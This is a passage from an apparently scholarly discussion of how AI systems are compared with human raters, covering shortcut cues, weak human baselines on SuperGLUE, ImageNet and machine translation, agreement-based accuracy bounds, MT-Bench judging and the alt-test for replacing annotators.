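It is difficult to edit a cue without also changing the quality being judged. In one of Bharadwaj and colleagues' examples, the longer answer about exercise recommends jogging for at least 30 minutes a day, which the short answer does not mention, and a reader could reasonably value the addition. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) used human raters to check for such changes. For each type of edit, three computer science graduates rated 250 pairs on a five-point scale, where 3 meant that the versions were equally good, and the study tested whether the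 average was within 0.3 of that. This is a useful safeguard, but people can rely on the same cues. Raters who are swayed by a confident tone will rate a more confident version as better, so for some cues an independent check is needed, such as looking up the facts.

HANS does the reverse by keeping the word overlap and changing whether the inference is valid. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) combines the two kinds of edit. It weakens or removes an attractive feature in the better answer and adds it to the worse one, so that a judge that follows the feature will choose wrongly.

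Testing on new sources and new raters does not require guessing which cue is responsible. Geva and colleagues recommend that different people produce the test data and the training data. New items may still contain old cues. According to *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), the labels of sentence pairs written by LLMs can also be predicted from the hypothesis alone.

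Gururangan and colleagues' method, which trains a model on the cue alone, takes less work than any of these. If a program that only counts words agrees with the raters almost as well as the model under test, then the test can't show whether the model is judging quality or counting words.

### What people and newer models do

People also take shortcuts, like the crowd workers who trusted a confident tone. McCoy and colleagues mention an experiment in which some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" then said that Jerry had played the violin. A model that prefers long answers exactly as much as its raters do can fairly be called human-level in that respect, but "human-level" would then include the raters' faults, and readers seldom take it to mean that.

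Using a cue is sometimes reasonable. Inferring "animal" from "dog" is valid, and Gururangan and colleagues warn that deleting the easy items would also delete real inferences of this kind. Similarly, a longer answer is sometimes more complete. The model errs when the cue and the quality support different verdicts and it follows the cue.

Newer models rely on such cues much less on the older tests. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on samples from HANS without training it on MNLI or giving it example answers.

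| Rule | BERT where the rule works | BERT where it misleads | GPT-4 where the rule works | GPT-4 where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the words appear in the premise | 95% | 16% | 96.7% | 100% |
| The words appear there in an unbroken run | 99% | 4% | 95.8% | 73.5% |
| They form a complete clause or phrase there | 98% | 16% | 96.7% | 80.0% |

Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, found that GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS overall, while a newly trained BERT scored 52%. The old failure is therefore specific to small models trained on MNLI, and using BERT's scores to judge current LLMs would be the kind of underclaiming that Bowman criticised.

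Other edits still lowered accuracy. When Yuan and colleagues added an irrelevant true statement such as "and green is not red" to the hypotheses, GPT-4's accuracy on MNLI items fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. With worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy fell less, from 83.0% to 67.3%. People might also hesitate over such an odd sentence, so the drop counts against a claim of human-level judgement only if their accuracy falls less.

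The evidence was still mixed by late 2026. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) reports that leading LLMs sometimes reach correct answers to hard science questions through invalid shortcuts, and that blocking these shortcuts lowers their scores by varying amounts. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested eight LLMs on MNLI items after removing information that a person would need. It also tested them on 368 new items to rule out memorisation. Some of these were in the style of MNLI and some lacked its cues, and all eight models showed the same shortcut pattern on them.

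That result shows that current models can exploit the cues when given little else, but it does not show that they depend on the cues when given the whole item. A person who knew how the crowd workers wrote their hypotheses could also do well without seeing the premise, but would presumably still read it when it was available.

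## Which humans is the model compared with?

The result of a comparison also depends on which people the researchers choose. Suppose a model gives the majority label to 90% of the comments on the gaming forum. If the raters are hurried crowd workers who each give that label 80% of the time, two of them agree on 68% of comments, and the model agrees with each of them on 74%, which is 6 points higher. Experienced moderators might have the same view of what counts as abuse but give the majority label 95% of the time. Two moderators would then agree on 90.5% of comments, and the same model would agree with each of them on 86%, which is 4.5 points lower.

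People may also do badly for reasons that have little to do with ability, such as low pay, vague instructions, a short time limit or missing context. They have usually seen far fewer labelled examples than the model, which may have trained on thousands from the same dataset.

### Human scores on language benchmarks

Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, looked into where the human scores on two well-known language tests came from. One was SQuAD, the reading-comprehension test in Bowman's example, and the other was SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks. The best systems beat the human score on six of the ten, including these four:

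| Task | People | Best system | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 89.0 | 92.4 | $23.75 |
| Questions that draw on several sentences (MultiRC) | 81.8 | 89.6 | not stated |
| Reading that needs common sense (ReCoRD) | 91.7 | 96.4 | $3.60 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) | 93.6 | 96.0 | $17.00 |

On almost all tasks, the systems answered every test question while people answered only a sample. The human score on BoolQ comes from 100 questions, about 3% of the test. With so few questions, a score of 89% could easily be 6 points too high or too low, so the systems' lead of 3.4 points might be due to chance.

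Declerck and colleagues suspect that poor pay lowered some of the human scores, especially on ReCoRD. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and the systems also outscored people on BoolQ, where people were paid the most.

Practice probably matters more. People saw 20 or 30 practice examples on several of the tasks, whereas the leading systems were trained further on each task's data. ChatGPT, which had no such training in early 2023, scored lower than people on all five of the tasks for which Declerck and colleagues give its results. On RTE, for example, it scored 85.2 and people scored 93.6. ChatGPT also differed from the leading systems in other ways, so the gap does not measure the effect of practice alone.

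Training on a dataset can also teach a model the quirks of its answer key. One SuperGLUE question asks what affects the motion of an object. The key marks "Mass of the object" as correct and "The object's mass" as incorrect, so anyone who answers consistently will get one wrong. A model may find patterns in the training data that predict such labels, but a person who has seen only a few examples has little chance of doing so.

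"Human performance" can mean the score of a panel or of an individual, depending on the benchmark. On six SuperGLUE tasks, the researchers admitted only workers who had done at least as well as the median in practice, then took a majority vote among five of them. Both choices helped the human score, so a system that beats it has beaten a small, selected panel. The first version of SQuAD compared one person's answer with the answers of others, which probably made people look worse than they were.

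Declerck and colleagues conclude that these tests do not support claims of superhuman ability. They add that, without better experiments, nobody can claim the opposite either.

### Five trained people on ImageNet

The 5.1% human error rate that Kaiming He's team beat in 2015 came from one person who had practised on 500 images. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues tested how well people could do with much more preparation.

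The five labellers all co-authored the study. They practised on groups of categories that people confuse, such as breeds of terrier or species of monkey, and found out after each image whether they had been right. They also wrote a 400-page guide to the differences between categories and consulted a dog competition judge. During the test, they could look at 100 example images for each category, compared with 13 in the 2015 study. They spent a median of 36 hours labelling 2,000 images.

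Half of these images came from the original ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer set built by closely following the original procedure. The scoring also changed, because ImageNet gives each photograph only one correct label, but a picture of a desk may also show a laptop and a mug. Three of the labellers reviewed the predictions of 72 models on about 40,000 images and recorded every correct label. People and models then had one guess per image, and any correct label counted.

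| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet, objects only | ImageNetV2, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest human score | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Median human score | 95.7% | 94.8% | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Highest human score | 97.3% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| Best model | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |

On the original images, the median labeller scored 0.2 percentage points higher than the best model, or two images in a thousand, which is a tie. The model beat two of the labellers and lost to the other three, so a study with only one labeller could have found the model either better or worse than a human.

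The gap between people and models was much clearer on the new images, where the median labeller led by 5.2 points and even the weakest was ahead. *ImageNetV2* images more often have several correct labels, and *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes much of the usual fall in models' scores to this. But Shankar and colleagues had already accepted any correct label, and their best model's score still fell by 5.9 points, while no labeller's score changed by more than a point.

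The labellers had the most trouble with animals. All five got the same ten images wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. On images of objects, every labeller beat the best model on both sets.

The labellers studied dog breeds for weeks, which few people would do, so their accuracy is not typical of people in general. Three of them had also helped write the answer key, although they then avoided the images for six months. Familiarity with the key does not explain the result, because the two labellers who had never seen the test images also beat the best model on both sets.

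All five labellers were 3 to 9 points more accurate than the models of early 2015, when researchers first claimed superhuman accuracy on ImageNet. The 2015 comparison used a different scoring rule, with five guesses per image, so the new study does not show that the earlier numbers were wrong. But the study supports the narrow wording that Lipton and Steinhardt preferred, because "human-level" meant the level of one person with much less training.

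### What reports leave out

Readers often can't tell what kind of human baseline they are looking at. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined the reports behind 101 tests of models that work with images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and of these, only one gave the time people had to answer and another the resolution of their screens. The time limit matters because a model that beats people who had ten seconds per image may lose to people who had a minute.

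Reporting standards have begun to ask for these details. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state:

- how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the developers recruited them
- how well they did, and how their test differed from the model's
- the conditions of the test, including what resources they could use

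A developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical, and offer another point of reference. For human baselines, Declerck and colleagues would also report the raters' pay, training, instructions and individual answers. The individual answers are especially useful because other researchers can use them to recalculate the baseline, for example by replacing a majority vote with the average rater's score, or by separating the best rater from the worst.

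These standards do not require the people to be experts. A comparison with hurried crowd workers can be sound, as long as the report describes them that way.

### Microsoft's claim of parity in translation

The effects of changing the human comparison are easier to see in machine translation, where researchers have changed one part of it after another. People usually have two roles in the comparison, as translators whose work the machine has to match and as raters who judge both the human and machine translations.

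Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, announced that a Microsoft system had matched professional translators. They informally defined parity as a bilingual person judging a machine's translation to be as good as a human one. For their test, they defined it statistically, as no significant difference between raters' scores for the machine and for the human translators.

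The two definitions are not equivalent. The scores may show no difference because the translations are equally good or because the test is not sensitive enough to detect one. If raters overlook most mistakes, a worse system can reach parity.

Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft used 2,001 sentences from the 2017 competition at WMT, an annual machine translation conference. Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time, and scored from 0 to 100 how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. This method followed best practice at the time, and the researchers published their data so that others could check the result. They also said that parity did not mean the translations were free of errors, and that the result might not carry over to other languages or kinds of text.

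The choice of translators affected the result in Microsoft's own study. Its system tied with the professionals but did significantly better than non-professionals who had translated the same material for a crowdsourcing service.

### Different texts, raters and context

About half of the Chinese sentences were originally written in English. The conference had them translated into Chinese, and Microsoft's system translated them back. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, so these sentences may have been easier for a machine to translate.

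In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) asked two professional translators and three language-technology researchers who were native speakers of Chinese to rank translations by Microsoft, Google and humans. The raters could see the sentences before and after each one. When the text was originally written in Chinese, they ranked the human translations significantly higher than Microsoft's. When it had been translated into Chinese from English, they ranked Microsoft's slightly higher, but the difference was not significant.

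When Toral and colleagues reanalysed Microsoft's own ratings using only the sentences originally written in Chinese, they found that the crowd workers had also scored the human translations significantly higher than the machine translations. Part of the apparent parity therefore came from the choice of sentences rather than the choice of raters.

The raters' expertise also mattered. On the original Chinese text, the professionals clearly preferred the human translations, while the researchers' preference was too small to be significant. The professionals also agreed with one another more, with a kappa of 0.25 compared with 0.13 among the researchers. Both figures are low, and two professionals are too few to represent the profession, but the direction of the results is consistent with an earlier finding that crowd workers are more lenient towards machine translations.

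In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) had professional translators choose between Microsoft's machine translation and a human translation, sometimes of isolated sentences and sometimes of whole news articles. One group saw the Chinese source and judged which translation conveyed its meaning better. Another group saw only the English and judged which translation was better written.

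| What the translators judged | Preferred the machine | Tie | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Meaning, whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Quality of the English, single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Quality of the English, whole articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

The translators preferred the human version significantly more often in every row except the first, the condition closest to Microsoft's test. The professional raters therefore found a difference in meaning only when they saw the whole article.

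In one article about a phone app, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, but Microsoft's system gave it three names, including "Twitter Move Car". A rater who sees only one sentence may accept any of these names, while a reader of the whole article would wonder whether they referred to the same app. Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately, which made such inconsistencies likely, and single-sentence ratings hid them.

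### A second professional translation

The result also depended on which professional translator the machine was compared with. For *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), Läubli, Castilho and colleagues ordered a second human translation from another company, which edited it heavily to make the English read well. When translators judged whole articles for meaning, they preferred the first human translation to the second by 64% to 27%. They preferred the second to Microsoft's machine translation by only 50% to 41%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

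One of the authors also checked 150 sentences from each version without knowing which was which.

| Version | Sentences with at least one error | Sentences with a wrong word | Sentences with a missing word |
|---|---|---|---|
| First human translation | 81 | 51 | 37 |
| Second human translation | 103 | 52 | 69 |
| Microsoft's system | 118 | 85 | 56 |

Even the better human translation had an error in more than half of its sentences. The heavily edited human translation was missing more words than the machine translation but had far fewer wrong ones. A test of accuracy against the heavily edited translation alone could have found parity, although raters strongly preferred its English to the machine's.

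Läubli and colleagues recommend professional raters, whole documents, texts in their original language and separate judgements of accuracy and fluency. They also advise against human translations that an editor has heavily revised for fluency. Their own experiments used few raters and only Chinese-to-English news, but a larger test of English-to-Czech translation supports their advice. In 2018, raters at WMT scored one system significantly above the human translation. In 2019, when the conference used only original texts and gave raters more context, the same system did significantly worse than the human translation.

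Those changes did not prevent new claims of parity. For German to English, the 2019 raters scored each translation by comparing it with a reference, a human translation used as the standard. The machines were compared with a second human translation, scored the same way. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) found signs that this second translation may have lost marks for differing from the reference, which would have helped the best machine match its score.

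### Human raters among the automatic measures

Researchers also use automatic measures, usually called metrics, to score translations quickly, and they judge each metric by how well it agrees with human ratings. Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, tested human raters in the same way. They took one set of expert ratings as the standard, then ranked metrics and other sets of human ratings together by how closely each agreed with it. They also made sure that no rater contributed to more than one set.

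In the 2020 English-to-German data, the best set of human ratings scored 96.5 out of 100 at ranking translation systems by quality, while the best metric scored 86.8. In the 2024 English-to-Spanish data, the only set of human ratings scored 80.1 and the best metric scored 86.1. Across seven test sets from 2020 to 2024, the best metrics often matched or beat the human raters.

Proietti and colleagues say that these results may indicate human-level performance, but they consider it premature to claim parity. They give several reasons:

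- People give scores in steps, while most metrics give finely graded ones. The method for comparing translations of the same sentence may favour fine grading. This can't explain the whole result, because metrics also matched people at ranking entire systems.
- Some of the human ratings may be poor. In the 2023 data for English to German, most of the human sets did no better at ranking systems than BLEU, an old metric that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference. That test set had only 145 text segments, so chance may also have played a part.
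- Some tests may be too easy. In the English-to-Spanish data, a metric that assesses only fluency ranked systems as well as the human raters did. If the systems seldom get the meaning wrong, a program can rank them well without checking the meaning.
- A metric may have learned one particular way of rating. The experts whose ratings served as the standard marked individual errors, while some of the other raters mainly gave overall scores. A metric trained to reproduce the error-based ratings can beat those people without being a better judge. One team reached exceptionally high agreement by fitting its metric to the very raters who supplied the standard.

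The fluency metric is the most troubling item on this list because it resembles the classifier that read only half of each sentence pair. A high score on that test is therefore weak evidence that a metric, or a person, has compared the translation with the original. Proietti and colleagues call for harder texts, material unlike the metrics' training data, and several expert ratings of each translation. They also cite evidence that metrics can miss specific mistakes, such as a wrong number or gender.

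### Machines move ahead of the human translation

More recent results suggest that the best systems now outperform many of the human translations used in these tests. At WMT, experienced raters mark and grade each error in the competing translations, and usually in the human reference too. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) collected the references' rankings from three years of these tests.

| Year | Languages | Rank of the human reference | Reference segments with an error |
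|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English to German | 1st and 3rd of 16 | 30% |
| 2022 | English to Russian | 1st of 16 | 41% |
| 2022 | English to Chinese | 1st of 13 | 86% |
| 2023 | English to German | 1st of 13 | 59% |
| 2023 | Hebrew to English | 1st of 13 | 30% |
| 2023 | Chinese to English | 12th of 16 | 87% |
| 2024 | English to German | 6th and 9th of 19 | 42% |
| 2024 | English to Spanish | 8th of 15 | 19% |
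| 2024 | Japanese to Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 32% |

(The English-to-German tests of 2022 and 2024 included two human references.)

In 2022 and 2023, a human reference came first in five of the six tests. The exception was Chinese to English in 2023, the direction in which Microsoft had claimed parity five years earlier. In 2024, no human reference came first.

This is better evidence than Microsoft had in 2018, because the raters were experienced and recorded specific errors instead of giving a quick overall score. But the ranks do not show how large the differences were, and the best of a dozen or more systems has an advantage over one or two human translations. A low rank may also reflect a poor reference. In the Chinese-to-English test, 87% of the reference's segments contained an error, though the English-to-Chinese reference had nearly as many and ranked first. Kim and colleagues therefore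 show that machines have beaten the translations the conference obtained, which may not be the best people can produce.

Current systems also still make mistakes that a competent translator would avoid. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) collected 3,456 of them, in 109 languages, for the Last Translation Benchmark. In one example, two new nurses share the men's 100-metre world record, so both must be men, but leading models translated "nurses" into Czech with a feminine word. People submitted these examples because leading models failed on them, so the collection, like the tests Bowman criticised, can't show how good the models usually are. But a system can make fewer errors than a translator overall and still make some that the translator would not.

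The researchers who challenged Microsoft in 2018 were right that its test did not establish parity. Within a few years, though, machines had caught up with professional translators, at least for some languages and texts. A weak human baseline is a reason to doubt the evidence for a claim, but it does not show how good the model is, let alone how good the next one will be. A model that beats hurried crowd workers on the gaming forum might also beat experienced moderators, and testing it against them would show whether it does.

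## When would the result show greater accuracy, or justify replacing a rater?

A fair win over well-chosen raters doesn't show whether the model is right more often than they are, or whether it can replace one of them. Agreement figures can't settle the first question directly because they don't include the correct label. The model can replace a rater without being more accurate than people, if it is good enough for the savings to justify using it.

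### Bounding accuracy without an answer key

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) gives a way to show that a model is more accurate than the average rater, even when nobody knows the correct labels. The method uses agreement figures to calculate the highest accuracy the average rater could have and the lowest the model could have. If the model's minimum is above the average rater's maximum, the model must be more accurate.

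The raters' maximum follows from the fact that two people who are both right about an item must agree on it. They therefore agree at least as often as they are both right. If each is right 90% of the time, independently of the other, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items. Raters who agree on only 81% of items therefore can't be right more than 90% of the time on average. In general,

$$\text{average rater accuracy} \le \sqrt{\text{pairwise human agreement}}$$

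This assumes that when one rater is right about an item, another is no less likely than usual to be right. The assumption is normally safe, because items that are easy for one person are often easy for others. It could fail if the raters had complementary expertise, for example if one was reliable only on medical questions and another only on legal ones.

Xu and colleagues calculate the bound in two ways. The stricter version counts each rater's agreement with themselves, which is always 100%, and this raises the bound considerably when there are only three or five raters. The other version leaves out self-agreement and is only approximate. For example, if one person answers every yes-or-no question correctly and another is right 60% of the time, they agree on 60% of the questions. The approximate bound is then √0.6, or about 77%, which is below their average accuracy of 80%.

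The model's minimum accuracy comes from how often it agrees with the human labels, normally the majority labels. Some of those labels may be wrong, and a model that agrees with a wrong label repeats the mistake. Xu and colleagues assume that when the human label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the correct label as to repeat the mistake. On that assumption, its accuracy is at least as high as its agreement with the human labels.

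Suppose the majority labels 900 of 1,000 comments correctly. A model agrees with the majority on 860 of those 900 and on 30 of the 100 that the majority got wrong, so its overall agreement is 89%. Since it repeats the majority's mistake on 30 comments, the assumption implies that it gives the correct label on at least 30 of the other 70. Its accuracy is then at least (860 + 30) / 1,000, which is also 89%.

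Xu and colleagues applied the method to the SNLI sentence pairs from earlier sections and to a set of sentences labelled by how positive or negative they are.

| Task | Raters' maximum, approximate | Raters' maximum, strict | Best model's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, three labels | 87.9% | 90.4% | 91.9% |
| Sentiment, two labels | 93.9% | 96.0% | 97.1% |
| Sentiment, five labels | 66.0% | 79.0% | 59.1% |

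The best models exceeded both bounds on the first two tasks. With five labels, no model exceeded either bound, but the models may still have been at least as accurate as the raters, whose true accuracy could be well below 66%.

To allow for chance, Xu and colleagues also calculated a confidence score for each win. The best SNLI model scored 0.9999 with the approximate bound, but the same method gives only about 0.7 with the strict bound. For two-label sentiment, the score was 0.62 even with the approximate bound.

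The second assumption is harder to accept than the first. Xu and colleagues tested both assumptions on pictures of 20 to 40 coloured shapes, where ten crowd workers named the most common colour or shape. The correct answer was known because a program had generated the pictures. Where the human label for shape was wrong, the weaker of two models was right 58% of the time and the stronger one 89%. But these models learned to detect objects in generated pictures, so they had little opportunity to learn the crowd workers' mistakes. Models trained on SNLI are tested against the same kind of human labels they learned from, and the dataset's shortcuts make those labels easier to reproduce. If a mistake is common in the labels, a model may well have learned it.

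The SNLI result therefore depends on an assumption that nobody has checked on SNLI. Xu and colleagues recommend testing the assumption by collecting a small set of correct labels wherever possible.

### GPT-4 on MT-Bench

One of the best-known examples of a model beating pairwise human agreement comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions on subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding. Judges compare two chatbots' answers and choose the better one. According to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), with ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with human judges 85% of the time, and the human judges agreed with one another 81%.

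The comparison between GPT-4 and individual people is fair, but GPT-4's lead is small. The 4-point difference comes from 859 comparisons between GPT-4 and people and 479 between people, so it is slightly less than two standard errors, even if we treat every comparison as independent. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and people agreed with each other 63% of the time.

The lead also does not show that GPT-4 was more accurate. Since √0.81 is 0.90, the human judges could have been right up to 90% of the time. GPT-4's agreement of 85% guarantees, at best, that it was right at least 85% of the time. These ranges overlap, so either could have been more accurate.

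No model, however good, could pass this test by agreeing with individual raters. The square-root ceiling on correlations applies here too, so a model's agreement with individual raters cannot exceed the square root of their agreement with one another, except by chance or because the panel is small.

To certify a model, researchers therefore have to compare it with pooled labels. This is the mixed comparison from the first section, but the human figure is fairer because taking the square root raises it. In the study of NLP papers, Gemini matched about 80% of the adjudicated labels, but it would have needed to match more than 89% to show greater accuracy.

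The MT-Bench figures imply that GPT-4 is more accurate than the human raters if all the items are equally hard and everyone's mistakes are independent. In that case, the two-label formula from earlier applies, with the correct label in place of the majority label. Human agreement of 81% then implies that each person is right about 89% of the time, and GPT-4's agreement of 85% implies that it is right about 94% of the time. This 5-point lead depends on what one assumes about the mistakes, and under other assumptions the same figures may not show that GPT-4 is more accurate.

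The study's follow-up questions offer a little support for GPT-4. When people had disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its judgement. People found it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Some of the original choices were probably mistakes, but people can also be persuaded by a fluent judgement to abandon a correct choice, so their willingness to change is weak evidence that GPT-4 was right.

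*Rating Roulette* (2025) reanalysed MT-Bench and did not reproduce GPT-4's lead over human agreement. People agreed with one another 82.7% of the time (alpha 0.478), while GPT-4 agreed with them 67.1% of the time (alpha 0.396). The 67.1% is close to the original figure with ties included, so a different treatment of ties may explain much of the change. Even so, the lead is poor evidence of greater accuracy, because it became a deficit of about 16 points under another analysis.

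### When raters share a mistake

The generous reading fails if raters tend to make the same mistakes and the model makes them too. For example, a test might contain 1,000 pairs of answers to factual questions. On 800 of them, each rater picks the better answer 93% of the time and the model does so 95% of the time. On the other 200, the worse answer repeats a popular misconception. 70% of the raters choose it, and the model always does because the misconception was common in its training data.

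Two raters then agree on 81% of the pairs, and the model agrees with each rater on 85% on average, just as on MT-Bench. But the average rater judges 80% of the pairs correctly, and the model only 76%. A second model that does equally well on the first 800 pairs, but whose judgements don't reflect the misconception, agrees with the raters less often than they agree with one another.

| | Agreement with one rater | Accuracy |
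|---|---|---|
| Average rater | 81% | 80% |
| Model that shares the misconception | 85% | 76% |
| Model that knows better | 77% | 96% |

Ranking the three by agreement puts them in exactly the wrong order.

Asking more people from the same pool makes the problem worse. A large panel's majority would be right on the first 800 pairs and wrong on the other 200. The model that shares the misconception would match the majority on 96% of all the pairs, well above the raters' maximum of 90%. Under Xu and colleagues' method, the model would then count as more accurate than the raters, although it is less accurate. The method fails here because its second assumption is false, since this model always repeats the majority's mistakes.

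A small amount of fact-checking would expose the problem. The model and the majority agree on 960 pairs but are wrong on 200 of them, so someone who checked 50 of the 960 would expect to find about ten mistakes. The check should cover pairs on which everyone agrees as well as those on which they differ, because checking only the latter would miss shared mistakes.

Selecting the items that people dispute can also make a labeller falsely appear better than people, as it did for the coin-tossing labeller. He and colleagues tested this with real raters of code summaries. On summaries whose content people rated as poor, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the pooled human label was 0.41 to 0.45, while agreement among the people was close to zero. They then repeated the analysis with a person in place of the model, using disagreement between the other two raters to select the disputed summaries. That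 person had a similar lead of 0.48 for summaries of Java code and 0.39 for Python. Since an ordinary rater can appear superhuman in this analysis, the model's lead is not evidence that it judges better than people.

### Answers that can be checked without raters

None of this applies when something other than human opinion determines whether an answer is right. A program that beats the best Go players is better at Go than they are, whether or not they approve of its moves. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. In 2026, AI systems produced computer-checked proofs of results that mathematicians had been trying to prove for decades. Such a result is beyond human-level, because no human had managed it. Comparing the systems' opinions with those of mathematicians would have shown only whether both expected the same answer.

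Experiments can also settle which answers are correct. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) cites a study in which LLMs predicted the results of neuroscience experiments with 81.4% average accuracy, compared with 63.4% for human experts. Agreement rates would have shown a much smaller lead. If each question had two possible answers and all mistakes were independent, two experts would agree on 54% of the questions and a model would agree with each expert on 58%, a lead of less than 5 points compared with 18 points in accuracy.

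Even with an answer key, comparing a model with the human average can be misleading. Calderon and colleagues give the example of a model that scores 70 on an exam where three people score 80, 80 and 20. The model scores above the human average of 60 but below two of the three people. They suggest reporting the share of people the model outscores, which is a third in this example.

Many tasks include both items with checkable answers and items without them. On MT-Bench, a researcher can check the solution to a mathematics problem, but two people may prefer different poems without either being wrong. A claim of greater accuracy makes sense when answers can be checked. When they can't, a researcher can test whether the model predicts what most people prefer, or whether it could replace one of them.

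### The alt-test

Calderon and colleagues designed the alternative annotator test, or alt-test, to decide whether an LLM can replace a human rater. For each rater, the test measures whether the model or that rater is closer to the remaining raters. Calderon and colleagues recommend using at least three raters and 50 to 100 items.

The ten customer reviews from the first section show how the comparison works, although ten items are too few for a real test. We first leave out rater A and compare both A's answers and the model's with those of B and C. On review 5, B, C and the model answered "complaint" but A did not, so the model does better. On review 2, all three raters answered "complaint" but the model did not, so A does better. On review 7, B and C gave different answers. Any label matches exactly one of them, so A and the model tie.

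The *advantage probability* is the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the rater who was left out. The test also calculates the rater's advantage probability over the model, and ties count for both.

| Rater left out | Model at least as good | Rater at least as good |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The test then subtracts a margin from the rater's figure because a model costs less. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. With a margin of 0.1, the model has to exceed 0.7 against A and B, and 0.8 against C. It does so against A and B but only equals 0.8 against C.

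The model must also exceed these figures by more than chance would explain. This is checked with a paired t-test for each rater, corrected because running several tests on the same data makes a false positive more likely. The model passes if its *winning rate*, the share of raters it succeeds against, is at least half. If the proportions in the table stayed the same, the model would need about 180 reviews to pass with a margin of 0.1, or about 50 with a margin of 0.2.

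The result therefore depends heavily on the margin. Calderon and colleagues tried a range of values on ten datasets and found that nearly every model passed with a margin above 0.3, and nearly all failed with one below 0.05. The larger margin for experts makes sense if the aim is to save their expensive time, but it also lets a model pass while falling further behind them. To show that a model is better than people, Calderon and colleagues would set the margin to zero and compare both with known answers.

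High advantage probabilities can be misleading too, because they include ties. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o did at least as well as the average expert 77% of the time, yet its winning rate was zero. None of the six LLMs passed on MT-Bench without worked examples, even with the margin of 0.2. By this standard, the results don't justify replacing the experts, though they don't prove that the models were worse, because the experts judged an average of only 82 items each.

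With the best prompts, at least one LLM passed on nine of the ten datasets. The results often depended on which quality the model was judging. On images of skin lesions, all the models that could read images passed on colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. On chatbots' replies to young LGBT people, the models all passed on sensitivity but failed on four other qualities, several of which require more emotional intelligence or understanding of the context. An organisation could reasonably give a model some parts of a rater's job and keep a person for the others.

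A model can also pass by always giving the same common score. In a collection of news summaries, experts gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. Mistral, the only model to use the top score about as often, passed for consistency even though its scores across the whole collection correlated at only 0.12 with the experts' scores. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a program that always gave the top score would pass too. They suggest giving more weight to items with uncommon labels, so that a program that missed the few inconsistent summaries would fail.

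### The best possible judge in the alt-test

Calderon and colleagues prove that a model gets the maximum advantage probability of 1 if it always gives the majority label or, for numerical scores, the average score. For labels, the model ties with the rater who is left out if that rater gave the majority label. If the rater gave another label, leaving them out removes a vote for that label but none for the majority label, so the model agrees with more of the remaining raters than the left-out rater does.

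The theorem implies that a model that corrected its raters' shared mistakes would do worse on the alt-test than one that repeated them. In the example of the misconception, the model that is right 76% of the time would score higher than the one that is right 96% of the time. Calderon and colleagues openly assume that the correct labels are unavailable and treat the raters' collective opinion as the best substitute. That assumption is reasonable for restaurant reviews, where raters seldom have a reason to make the same mistake, but less so for medical advice or confident false statements.

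A model may also pass because its raters were careless, so Calderon and colleagues recommend a smaller margin when agreement is low. If a single trusted expert has labelled some of the items, it is better to hire less expensive raters and test whether they or the model come closer to the expert's labels. The result then depends on the expert's accuracy instead of on the opinions of the people the model would replace.

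### Mixed panels

The alt-test needs the same people to label many of the same items, but in large projects each person often labels only a few. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, introduced a version for this situation. It requires at least three human labels for each item, but it doesn't matter who gave them. The AltRA-Test has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of items from the dataset, allowing repeats, and three human labels for each.
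2. Make a copy of the sample in which the model's label replaces one of the three human labels.
3. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for both versions, and subtract the all-human alpha from the mixed one.
4. Add a margin equal to 10% of the human disagreement, which is one minus the all-human alpha.
5. Repeat this several hundred times. The model passes if the result is above zero in about 95% of the repetitions.

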